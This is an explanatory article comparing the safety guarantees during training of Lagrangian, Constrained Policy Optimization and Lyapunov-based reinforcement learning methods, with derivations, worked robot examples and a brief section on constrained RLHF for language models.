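# Constrained Policy Optimization and Lyapunov-based safe reinforcement learning: what each guarantees during training

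## What it means for learning to be safe while it is going on

In reinforcement learning, a system learns a task by trying out actions and collecting a numerical reward for the results. This has had striking success in games and simulators, where a bad move harms nobody, but a physical machine can break something or hurt someone before it has learned to behave well. Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield that deals with such harm. Three of its approaches are Lagrangian methods, which add an adjustable penalty for harm; Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits how far each update may change the system's behaviour; and Lyapunov-based methods, which turn an overall limit on harm into a condition at every state. All three are called "safe", but they guarantee different things during training.

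In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained simulated versions of two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to walk from scratch. Both learned from about 13 minutes of movement, during which they fell about 440 times, or roughly once every two seconds. Without the method's two main components (stiff joint control and mirrored copies of the data), the average was over 2,000 falls. In the runs that succeeded, 99% of the falls happened before the robot could walk. The reward already included a penalty for falling, which discouraged falling but didn't limit the number of falls during training. These falls were harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot each one requires a reset and wears down the hardware.

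An external system can protect a robot while it learns. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) describes a teacher system that shields a real humanoid, detects its failures and resets it, although payload limits rule out larger robots for now. Such protection does less for bystanders. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial arm that, while learning to assemble a new product, could damage itself or the plant, or injure people working nearby. Developers can avoid much of this risk by training in simulation, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected training to move into the real world because things like human behaviour are hard to simulate.

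### The constrained decision problem

At each time step the robot is in a state s (the angles and speeds of its joints and the tilt of its trunk) and takes an action a. For the humanoid, an action sets target positions for twelve leg joints, and the robot takes fifty actions a second. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. After an action, the robot moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which the learner usually does not know. The learner receives a reward R(s,a,s′), here for forward motion, and a cost C(s,a,s′), say 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise.

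A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later events count for less, so that a cost t steps ahead has weight γ^t. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 the sum is 100, which means that the learner looks ahead about 100 steps, or two seconds for this robot. The expected discounted totals are the return and the cost return:

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

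where E is the average over all the trajectories that π can produce. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the problem of maximising J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. A policy that meets the limit is feasible. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999, and point out that the best feasible policy may have to randomise: a blend of two ways of acting can meet a limit exactly when neither way does so alone.

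Keeping reward and cost separate lets whoever sets up the problem state how many falls are acceptable, instead of guessing how many metres of walking one fall is worth.

### From one policy to the next

Learning produces a sequence of policies, and the safety question is how much the cost return can change from one to the next. The value function V_C^π(s) is the expected discounted cost from state s onward under π. The action-value function Q_C^π(s,a) is the same quantity when the first action is a and π takes over afterwards. Their difference is the cost advantage:

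A_C^π(s,a) = Q_C^π(s,a) − V_C^π(s)

A positive cost advantage means that the action brings more future cost than the policy's average at that state. The discounted state distribution records where a policy spends its time, with early steps counting for more:

d^π(s) = (1−γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

(The superscript distinguishes it from the limit d.) With these definitions, the change in cost return from an old policy π to a new policy π′ has an exact expression, the performance difference identity:

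J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = (1/(1−γ)) × E[ A_C^π(s,a) ], with s drawn from d^{π′} and a from π′

The change in cost return from the old policy to the new one equals the old policy's average cost advantage over the states the new policy visits and the actions it chooses there, multiplied by the horizon, 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100, so an average cost advantage of 0.01 raises the cost return by 1.

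The identity comes from Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), and the lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* derives it step by step. On average, the cost advantage at step t equals the cost of that step, plus γV_C^π(s_{t+1}), minus V_C^π(s_t). Summing these along a trajectory of the new policy π′, with weight γ^t on step t, cancels every value term except the first. This leaves the total discounted cost of π′ minus V_C^π(s_0), which averages to J_C(π′) − J_C(π).

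Nobody has run the new policy yet, so data from the old policy can give estimates of A_C^π but cannot directly show which states π′ will visit. A new gait, for example, may carry the robot into postures that the old one never reached. CPO keeps the two policies close so that we can use the old policy's states in place of the new one's with a bounded error. A Lyapunov condition on cost has to hold at every state, so it covers whichever states the new policy visits.

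"Close" needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities at a state:

D_KL(π′‖π)[s] = Σ_a π′(a|s) log( π′(a|s) / π(a|s) )

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they agree. If the current policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, a shift to 60/40 gives a divergence of about 0.02 and a shift to 90/10 gives about 0.37. Achiam and colleagues average this divergence over the states that the current policy visits, and the policies whose average stays below a chosen step size form the trust region.

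### Four strengths of guarantee

"Safe during training" can mean at least four things.

(a) The weakest guarantee is safety at convergence, which means that the final policy meets the limit but earlier policies may not. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) calls this lack of safety during training a major drawback of methods that are only asymptotically safe. The guarantee may be enough in a simulator, but it is nearly useless for the humanoid because almost all the falls happen before convergence.

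(b) A stronger guarantee is that every policy the learner runs will exceed the limit by at most a known amount, which shrinks with the size of the update step. The guarantee is more useful when this amount is small. If the limit is 25, a maximum overshoot of 1 is reassuring, while a maximum of 1,000 would rule out very little.

(c) The next guarantee is that every policy meets the limit and that future cost is bounded from every state, not just from the start. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) obtains this from a function L(x) that is never smaller than the expected future cost from state x and is at most d at the starting state. L(x) may well exceed d at other states, so a robot that has already stumbled into a bad posture has a bound on its future cost, but that bound may be high.

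(d) The last kind applies to every state rather than to an average of costs. With high probability, the system stays inside a certified set throughout learning. Control engineers use the term forward invariance, which *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) explains as the property that every trajectory starting in the safe set remains there for all time. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) use a region of attraction, a set that the system never leaves and from which it returns to its target. They trained a controller for a simulated inverted pendulum, which never fell during learning. Their guarantee requires a statistical model with reliable error bars, and continuous dynamics.

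Lagrangian methods aim at (a), CPO at (b), Lyapunov methods for CMDPs at (c), and Lyapunov methods from stability theory at (d).

The literature sometimes blurs the safety a method aims for with the safety it delivers when run. Chow and colleagues describe CPO's policy as safe during training, but *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists CPO among the algorithms that ensure safety only at convergence and may violate constraints before then. That paper requires every policy the learner executes to satisfy J_C(π) ≤ d, from the first episode on.

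Even that standard sets no fixed limit on total harm, because cost adds up over all the policies a learner runs. *SHAPO* (2026) treats this sum as the main quantity to reduce. Suppose every policy in the humanoid's training met a limit of 0.1 expected falls per 12-second episode. The 83-minute training budget in *STRIDE* would fit about 415 episodes, so the limit would still allow about 40 falls. That is far fewer than 440, but it may be too many for an expensive robot.

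### What an average can hide

Guarantees (a) to (c) all concern expected cost, and limiting an average does little to limit the worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, yet one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit. If a factory arm's cost were 1 for a scratched part and 1,000 for an injured worker, a limit of 25 per episode would allow one injury in every 40 episodes.

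A limit on the average cost per episode also limits high-cost episodes, though loosely. If costs are never negative and average at most 25, at most a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more, and the worst tenth can average at most 250.

Tetteh and Fleming tested trained policies from five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, running each for 100 episodes with a cost limit of 25. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, a form of conditional value at risk (CVaR), was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. In eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, the mean cost also exceeded the limit, so the mean alone was enough to reveal the violation. The exception was CPO on a task called PointGoal1, where the mean cost was 19 but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139 and accounted for nearly three quarters of the total cost. That result comes from three training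 runs, and the policies had learned little of the task, with a return of 2.9 against about 25 for the best algorithms. All these tests used finished policies, so they do not show how bad the worst episodes were during learning.

A suitable choice of cost partly solves this problem. Chow and colleagues show how to make the expected total cost equal the probability of ever entering a hazardous region. They add a flag to the state that records whether the system has already been there, and count only the first visit. The undiscounted total for an episode is then either 0 or 1, so a limit of d = 0.01 means at most one bad episode in a hundred on average. This cost seems natural for falls, but it works less well where harms differ greatly in size, since a scrape and a collapse would count the same.

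Some limits must hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues mention the torque limits of a robot's motors, where exceeding the limit once can cause irreversible damage. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that meeting a budget in expectation does not guarantee that such limits hold, because isolated unsafe actions can fit within the budget. Engineers often enforce these limits with a separate filter that checks each action before the machine carries it out.

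### Why safe learning usually needs a safe start

Guarantees (b) to (d) usually assume that the learner starts with a feasible policy. The learner has to run some policy before it has any data, and if it knows nothing about the machine, any first policy could be disastrous. Vignola and colleagues call the problem ill-posed without prior knowledge. Berkenkamp and colleagues add that, without some assumption of smoothness, even a slight change to a safe policy could produce drastically different behaviour, so the learner needs more than a safe starting policy.

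The assumption takes a different form in each method. In the theoretical version of CPO's update, keeping a feasible policy unchanged is always permitted. From an infeasible start, there may be no policy within the trust region that meets the limit. The implemented algorithm then takes recovery steps, which ignore reward and only lower cost, and the policies it runs in the meantime violate the limit. Chow and colleagues build their Lyapunov function around a feasible baseline policy, and suggest as one example the policy with the lowest possible cost return. On an unfamiliar machine, though, that policy must itself be learned, which can cause accidents. Berkenkamp and colleagues require a controller that stabilises the system in some small set of states, and warn that it is not safe to use outside that set. An engineer might design this controller from a rough physical model.

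*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) shows how the achievable guarantee depends on what the learner knows at the start. If the learner knows a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose cost is below the limit, it can learn with zero violation at a chosen high probability. If it knows only that such a policy exists and what its cost would be, the aim drops to bounded violation. The margin below the limit matters because a policy exactly at the limit leaves no room to try others that might have a slightly higher cost.

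Learning can start safely from recorded data. Vignola and colleagues tested their method on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind an obstacle. They fitted the model and an initial policy to a dataset of real drives before letting the car learn online. Over three runs, the policy earned more reward than the initial one and stayed within the safety limit, while a comparison version that relied on its average cost estimate had higher costs during training.

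The humanoid that falls every two seconds has no feasible policy to start from. It would break any sensible limit on falls in its first episode. A guarantee that every policy stays within the limit cannot apply until someone supplies a policy that already meets it, perhaps a controller that only keeps the robot standing.

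## Lagrangian methods: what is proved, and why violations occur on the way

A Lagrangian method replaces the cost limit with a penalty on cost. The learner maximises reward minus ν times cost, where ν is the Lagrange multiplier. A second rule raises ν while the cost return is above the limit and lowers ν while it is below.

The multiplier has to be adjustable because nobody knows the right value in advance. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) trained simulated robots to move while keeping their average motor torque below 25%. With the multiplier fixed at 0.1, a swimming robot used 32.8%, while a hopping robot used only 15.7% and earned a third of the reward it earned with no penalty. With an adjustable multiplier, the two robots ended at 24% and 26%.

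### From a limit to a price

The Lagrangian combines reward, cost and limit in one expression:

L(π, ν) = J(π) − ν (J_C(π) − d), with ν ≥ 0

Suppose that an opponent picks ν to make L as small as possible. Against a feasible policy the opponent can do no better than ν = 0, which leaves L = J(π). Against an infeasible policy a larger ν always lowers L, without end. Maximising over π the worst that the opponent can do therefore gives back the original constrained problem. Lagrangian methods work on the problem with the order swapped:

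min over ν ≥ 0 of max over π of L(π, ν)

For a fixed ν, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward R − νC, since νd is a constant. For a fixed policy, the slope of L in ν is d − J_C(π). A step of size α down that slope, with ν kept at zero or above, gives the multiplier update:

ν ← max(0, ν + α (J_C(π) − d))

A solution is a saddle point, a pair (π, ν) at which no other policy raises L and no other multiplier lowers it. Small steps matter because L is linear in ν. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an exact minimisation would therefore send ν to zero for every policy under the limit and to its maximum for every policy over it. The paper adds a quadratic term so that the multiplier responds smoothly.

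### What the theorems cover

Swapping the order could change the optimal value, and the difference is the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is zero for CMDPs if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). J(π) is linear in the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state and action, although it is not concave in the policy itself. Any weighted average of two achievable sets of shares is also achievable. The best attainable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, and a standard theorem of convex analysis implies that the gap is zero.

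Neural networks cannot represent every policy, so there is still a small gap. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε at every state, the gap is at most a constant times ε times the horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Paternain and colleagues note that the usual networks, which output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action, generally don't meet this assumption.

The theorem also bounds the number of multiplier steps, and the bound grows with the square of the distance between the starting multiplier and the optimal one. This result assumes that the learner nearly solves the inner problem at each step. The value of the penalized problem converges, but the theorem does not limit the cost return of the policies the learner runs during the search.

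Tessler and colleagues proved convergence to a feasible policy when the policy and multiplier are updated together. Their proof needs bounded values and noise, step sizes that shrink at suitable rates, and a multiplier that moves ever more slowly relative to the policy. It also assumes that every local minimum of the cost return is feasible. This is a strong assumption for the humanoid, which could settle into a gait that still causes too many falls but that no small change improves.

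The proof requires the multiplier to change slowly. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) noted that this allows many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

Results for the algorithms used in practice are weaker still. Most use a learner such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which clips how far each update can shift the action probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved that PPO with a multiplier comes within some distance of a stationary point, on average over training. But their bound for the multiplier includes a term of the order of the largest possible gap between cost and limit, and more training doesn't shrink that term, so we can conclude little about violations from the theorem.

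Many of the stronger guarantees hold only for a mixture policy, which keeps every policy from training and draws one at random for each run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that a single policy drawn this way may violate the limit badly. In practice developers deploy the last policy, which these guarantees don't cover.

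### A run in numbers

A constructed example shows how a mixture of policies can meet the limit while individual policies in it exceed it. A walking robot discovers a faster, riskier gait, and each extra unit of cost return brings one extra unit of reward, so the right value for the multiplier ν is 1. The limit is 25, the first policy has a cost return of 5, and ν starts at 0. After each policy runs, ν is updated with α = 0.02. The policy update then changes the cost return by 10 × (1 − ν), but never takes it below zero.

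| Policy | Cost return | Multiplier after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 35.0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 43.0 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 47.4 | 1.01 |
| 7 | 47.3 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 42.8 | 1.81 |
| 9 | 34.7 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 24.6 | 2.00 |
| 11 | 14.7 | 1.79 |
| 12 | 6.8 | 1.43 |
| 13 | 2.5 | 0.98 |
| 14 | 2.8 | 0.53 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 15.6 | 0.00 |
| 17 | 25.6 | 0.01 |

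The multiplier stays at zero until a policy has broken the limit. It then takes three updates to reach 1, and by that point the cost return is nearly twice the limit. When the cost return falls back to 25, the multiplier is 2, so the cost keeps falling to 2.5 and the robot gives up most of the reward that the limit allows. Low costs then bring the multiplier back to zero, and the cycle repeats.

Policies 4 to 17 have an average cost return of 25.0, so a mixture of them meets the limit almost exactly, yet half of them exceed it. Many published bounds on total violation allow the same cancellation, with a cautious policy offsetting an unsafe one. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gave the first bound for this family of methods that doesn't allow such offsetting. Its algorithm learns a model of the environment and uses a regularised update.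 The total excess grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average excess tends to zero, although any one early policy may still be far over the limit. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) tightens the bound by having the learner aim below the limit by a margin that shrinks over time.

Starting with a high multiplier only delays violations. If ν starts at 3 in the example, the cost return drops to zero for four policies, ν decays because no policy violates the limit, and the cost return then climbs to the same peak of about 47. The first violation comes at policy 9 instead of policy 4. Even starting ν at exactly 1 leads to a peak of 45, because ν falls while the early policies are under the limit.

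Starting with a low multiplier carries a further risk in real training, where the learner must estimate costs from data. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, explain that a small multiplier combined with inaccurate cost estimates lets the policy keep sampling actions with high reward and high cost. There is also no standard starting value, because the right multiplier depends on the units of reward, and multiplying every reward by ten makes the right multiplier ten times larger.

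### Repairs from control theory

Stooke and colleagues treated the multiplier as a controller meant to hold the cost at its limit. The standard update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier determines how fast the cost changes, and the cost determines how fast the multiplier changes, so the pair oscillates like a weight on a spring. In the example above, nothing damps the oscillation. In a real problem, the curvature of the reward and cost may damp it somewhat, but Stooke and colleagues still saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried.

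A larger α shrinks the swings. In their experiments, though, a very fast multiplier jumped between extremes and the final reward suffered. They added two terms instead, which gives a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

ν = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current violation J_C(π) − d, I is the running sum of violations (never below zero), and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The constants K set the strength of each term. The proportional term reacts to a violation at once and fades as the violation shrinks. The derivative term responds to rising cost, so it can act before the cost reaches the limit.

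With K_I = 0.02 and K_P = 0.05, the cost in the worked example peaks at 38 instead of 47 and then settles just under 25. Adding a derivative term with K_D = 0.05 lowers the peak to about 35, which reduces the overshoot but does not eliminate it. Stooke and colleagues found that, on a simulated four-legged robot, the proportional term damped most of the oscillation and the derivative term removed the overshoot.

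They offered no theorem about violations under the new rule and left a more rigorous analysis to later work. *BCPPO* (2026) proves that, for a PID multiplier with an added guard, the running sum stops growing while the multiplier is at its maximum. The paper states that this doesn't prove convergence of the multiplier or of the policy.

An independent comparison in *Saute RL* (2022) was less favourable to PID, finding no significant difference from a plain multiplier even after considerable tuning. While learning to drive a simulated car to a goal, the PID version had a lower mean cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile episode cost (83 against 64).

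Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed a different controller, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It has two additions:

- A moving target replaces the fixed limit. The target starts at the current cost and its current trend, and approaches d smoothly. If the cost starts at 85 and is level, the limit is 25 and the speed setting is 0.1, the target is about 49 after 20 units of time and 27 after 50.
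- An observer estimates how much the cost is drifting for reasons that the controller doesn't model, such as noise and changes in the policy. The multiplier then compensates for that drift, as well as for the distance from the target.

The moving target permits violations early in training by design, so the method is unsuitable for a robot that must never exceed the limit. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model where the multiplier acts directly on the cost's acceleration, ADRC estimates the drift with less error than integral control and, at suitable settings, with less delay. The theorem doesn't bound the cost return of a neural-network policy.

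Their experiments did measure training. With PPO and a limit of 25, over five random seeds, they recorded the share of training episodes whose cost exceeded the limit and the average cost per episode:

| Task | Episodes over the limit: plain / PID / ADRC | Average cost: plain / PID / ADRC |
|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90% / 85% / 50% | 84 / 69 / 34 |
| CarCircle | 47% / 53% / 21% | 34 / 31 / 19 |
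| RacecarGoal | 81% / 72% / 47% | 54 / 49 / 30 |
| RacecarPush | 58% / 71% / 47% | 36 / 50 / 29 |

The percentages measure how many episodes exceeded the limit, whereas a CMDP limits the average cost. A policy whose average cost equals the limit could exceed it in about half its episodes without violating the constraint. The average costs are therefore more informative, and with ADRC they were still above 25 on three of the four tasks. PID did worse than the plain multiplier on RacecarPush by both measures.

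The gains also depended on the learner. With DDPG and TD3, two algorithms that reuse old data, about 99% of CarButton episodes exceeded the limit under every multiplier rule. The paper's main table and its appendix list some figures for these two learners under different tasks, with the plain and PID values swapped, so the PPO results are safer to rely on. On a hopping robot, ADRC with the learner TRPO cut the share of violating episodes from 39% to 1%, but the reward fell by a quarter.

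### Augmented Lagrangians

A related fix, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a quadratic penalty to the objective. The effective multiplier becomes max(0, ν + ρ(J_C(π) − d)), where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. This has much the same effect as the proportional term in PID. The penalty also starts to act before the cost return reaches the limit d, at d − ν/ρ. With ν = 1, ρ = 0.1 and a limit of 25, it starts at 15.

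Lu and colleagues used this form to prove a guarantee for the last policy instead of a mixture. After T rounds, that policy's violation is at most of order 1/√T. But each round is itself a long search for a policy, and the theorem doesn't cover the policies tried during that search. For problems small enough to list every state, the full method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations to come within ε of the optimum, so halving the error can take 64 times as many. On a small grid task, the violation shrank smoothly during training, while a standard method kept oscillating. On larger simulated control tasks, the method performed about as well as established baselines.

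*CSPO* (2026) warns that in deep reinforcement learning the shared penalty setting ρ can make the multiplier grow too quickly and bring the oscillation back. Cheng and colleagues report consistently fewer violations than earlier methods when an augmented Lagrangian guides a diffusion policy, which builds each action by removing noise in steps. Their theory addresses the stability of that process and shows that the method leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee that every policy during training is feasible.

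### Why it remains the usual baseline

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes Lagrangian methods as dominant in safe reinforcement learning without a model of the environment. They are dominant mostly because they are convenient. A developer can keep an existing learner, add an estimate of future cost, and update one extra number per constraint. The methods need no feasible starting policy, which suits the humanoid that cannot yet stand, and they work whether or not the learner reuses old data. Achiam and colleagues tested CPO against a method of this kind.

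Lagrangian methods have also been applied to language models because of the same convenience. Developers often tune these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each response. *Safe RLHF* (2023) framed this as a CMDP, with one model scoring helpfulness and a separate cost model scoring harmfulness. PPO maximises expected helpfulness while a multiplier keeps the average harm score across prompts and responses within a limit.

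*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets the limit, and provides a guarantee that holds with a chosen high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the multiplier, which changes during training, with a fixed penalty. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps the multiplier and proves that its algorithms converge to the optimum at a known rate. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, without changing its weights.

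These guarantees concern the trained model or the algorithm's convergence, and none limits the harm score of each intermediate model. The lack of such a limit matters less here than for a robot, as long as the responses sampled during training go only to the scoring models. It would matter for a language model that learned while serving real users or operating real tools, because its intermediate versions could do harm.

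## What is proved about one CPO update

Achiam and colleagues proved an upper bound on the cost return of the policy produced by an exact CPO update. None of the theorems about Lagrangian methods gives such a bound for the next policy the learner runs. At common settings, the CPO bound allows the policy to exceed the cost limit by an enormous amount, so the proof is more useful for its reasoning than for the number it produces.

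### From the identity to a bound

Let g(s) be the cost advantage of the old policy π at state s, averaged over the actions of the new policy π′:

g(s) = E[ A_C^π(s,a) ], with a from π′

In this notation the performance difference identity is

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = (1/(1−γ)) × Σ_s d^{π′}(s) g(s)

The learner can estimate g(s) at the states it has visited by weighting each recorded action according to how likely the new policy is to choose it. It has no data on d^{π′}, and the proof works around this in four steps.

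1. Replace d^{π′} with d^π, the old policy's states. The result, (1/(1−γ)) Σ_s d^π(s) g(s), is the surrogate for the change in cost. Let ε_C be the largest absolute value of g(s) over all states. The error of the surrogate is then at most ε_C/(1−γ) times Σ_s |d^{π′}(s) − d^π(s)|, the total shift in states.
2. Bound the shift in states by the change in actions. The total variation distance, D_TV(π′‖π)[s] = ½ Σ_a |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)|, is the share of probability that the new policy moves from some actions to others. Going from 50/50 to 60/40 gives 0.1. The shift in states is at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the average of D_TV over the old policy's states.
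3. Convert to KL divergence with Pinsker's inequality, D_TV ≤ √(D_KL/2). For the change from 50/50 to 60/40, this is almost an equality.
4. Move the average inside the square root. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. The average D_TV is therefore at most √(D̄_KL/2), where D̄_KL is the KL divergence averaged over the old policy's states.

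Step 2 holds because the two policies' action choices at a state can be matched except with probability D_TV. One different action can change every later state, and those later steps have a total discounted weight of at most γ/(1−γ). The factor of 2 appears because the sum counts any shifted probability twice, at the state it leaves and at the state it moves to.

Together, the steps give

J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + (1/(1−γ)) E[ A_C^π(s,a) ] + (√2 γ ε_C/(1−γ)²) √D̄_KL

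with s from d^π and a from π′. Achiam and colleagues proved this for finite numbers of states and actions. The same steps work for a robot's continuous states, with integrals in place of sums, as long as ε_C is finite.

The average in step 2 was the main advance. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced TRPO, gave a bound that used the largest divergence at any state. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) replaced that maximum with an average, using a lemma that the CPO proof also uses. A learner can estimate an average from the states it has visited, but finding the maximum would require checking every state, which it cannot do in a large problem. The CPO bound still contains one maximum, inside ε_C.

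A constructed example shows how loose the bound can be. A robot is either steady or stumbling. When it is steady, a careful step keeps it steady and a fast step makes it stumble. A stumble costs 1, and the robot is steady again one step later. With γ = 0.99, suppose the old policy takes a fast step 10% of the time and the new one 14.7% of the time, which gives an average KL divergence of just under 0.01. The cost return rises from 9.01 to 12.70. The surrogate predicts 12.86, which overestimates the cost by 0.16. The bound allows an error of 36 after step 2 of the proof and 59 after step 4. Most of the slack comes from step 2, which allows for one different action changing the whole future, whereas this robot recovers immediately.

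### The cautious update

The bound leads directly to an update that never breaks the limit. Let π_k be the current policy and A^{π_k} its reward advantage, which has the same definition as the cost advantage but with rewards. Achiam and colleagues consider choosing the next policy π to

maximise E[ A^{π_k}(s,a) ] − α_k √D̄_KL(π‖π_k)

subject to J_C(π_k) + (1/(1−γ)) E[ A_C^{π_k}(s,a) ] + β_k √D̄_KL(π‖π_k) ≤ d

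The coefficients α_k and β_k penalize moving away from the current policy. They must be at least √2 γ ε/(1−γ) and √2 γ ε_C/(1−γ)², respectively, where ε is the reward counterpart of ε_C. The left side of the constraint is then an upper bound on the new policy's cost return, so any policy that satisfies the constraint also satisfies J_C(π) ≤ d. If π_k is feasible, a solution exists, because staying at π_k makes both added terms zero.

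The reward return cannot fall either. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) explains the general pattern for TRPO, where the objective is a lower bound on the true return and equals it at the current policy. A policy that maximises the bound must therefore do at least as well as the current one. A learner that started from a feasible policy and used this update with exact quantities would run only feasible policies.

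It would also learn very slowly. With γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, β_k is about 1,400. Suppose the current policy's cost is 1 below the limit and the surrogate predicts no change in cost. The new policy could then have an average KL divergence of only 5 × 10⁻⁷ from the old one, about 1/20,000 of the 0.01 that Achiam and colleagues used in their experiments. Since KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in action probabilities, those probabilities could change only about 1/140 as much.

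Other proofs of guaranteed improvement lead to similarly small steps. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) considers a new policy that follows the old one most of the time and a greedier one the rest. One of its guaranteed step sizes gives the greedier policy a weight of at most (1−γ)/2, or 0.5% at γ = 0.99.

The coefficients ε and ε_C also depend on the policy that the update has yet to choose. A developer would therefore have to use upper bounds for them, which would make the steps even smaller.

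### The update with a fixed trust region

TRPO already faced this problem for reward, and its solution was to limit the KL divergence instead of penalising it, which allows larger updates. CPO does the same. Its update is to

maximise E[ A^{π_k}(s,a) ]

subject to J_C(π_k) + (1/(1−γ)) E[ A_C^{π_k}(s,a) ] ≤ d and D̄_KL(π‖π_k) ≤ δ

where δ is the step size. (In practice the algorithm solves an approximation of this problem.) The constraint now applies to the surrogate alone, with no allowance for its error. The error is at most the last term of the earlier bound with D̄_KL = δ, which gives the guarantee for the new policy π_{k+1}:

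J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1−γ)²

Here ε_C is the same maximum over all states as in step 1.

The reward guarantee weakens too, and an update from a feasible policy can now lower the reward return by at most the same expression with ε in place of ε_C.

The permitted overshoot does not build up from one update to the next. The constraint limits the current cost return plus the predicted change, so after an overshoot the next update has to bring the predicted total back to d. This is possible only if some policy in the trust region satisfies this constraint. If none does, the algorithm takes a recovery step and the formula no longer applies.

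### The numbers

The table gives the permitted overshoot at a step size of δ = 0.01, as a multiple of ε_C. For comparison, it shows the largest possible cost return when each step costs 0 or 1.

| Discount factor γ | Overshoot by the formula | Overshoot if the two policies shared no states | Largest possible cost return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.7 ε_C | 20 ε_C | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1,400 ε_C | 200 ε_C | 100 |
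| 0.995 | 5,600 ε_C | 400 ε_C | 200 |

Achiam and colleagues used the last setting, γ = 0.995, in their experiments.

The third column follows from step 1 alone. Even if the new policy never visited any of the old policy's states, the total shift in states would be 2, so the error cannot exceed 2ε_C/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, the published formula is seven times looser than this trivial limit, and it is tighter only when δ is below about 0.0002.

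With a limit of 25 and a largest possible cost return of 100, no policy can overshoot by more than 75. At γ = 0.99, the formula therefore gives a tighter bound than this only if ε_C is below about 0.054. When ε_C = 0.1, bringing the permitted overshoot below 1 requires δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, the same step that the cautious update takes with a margin of 1.

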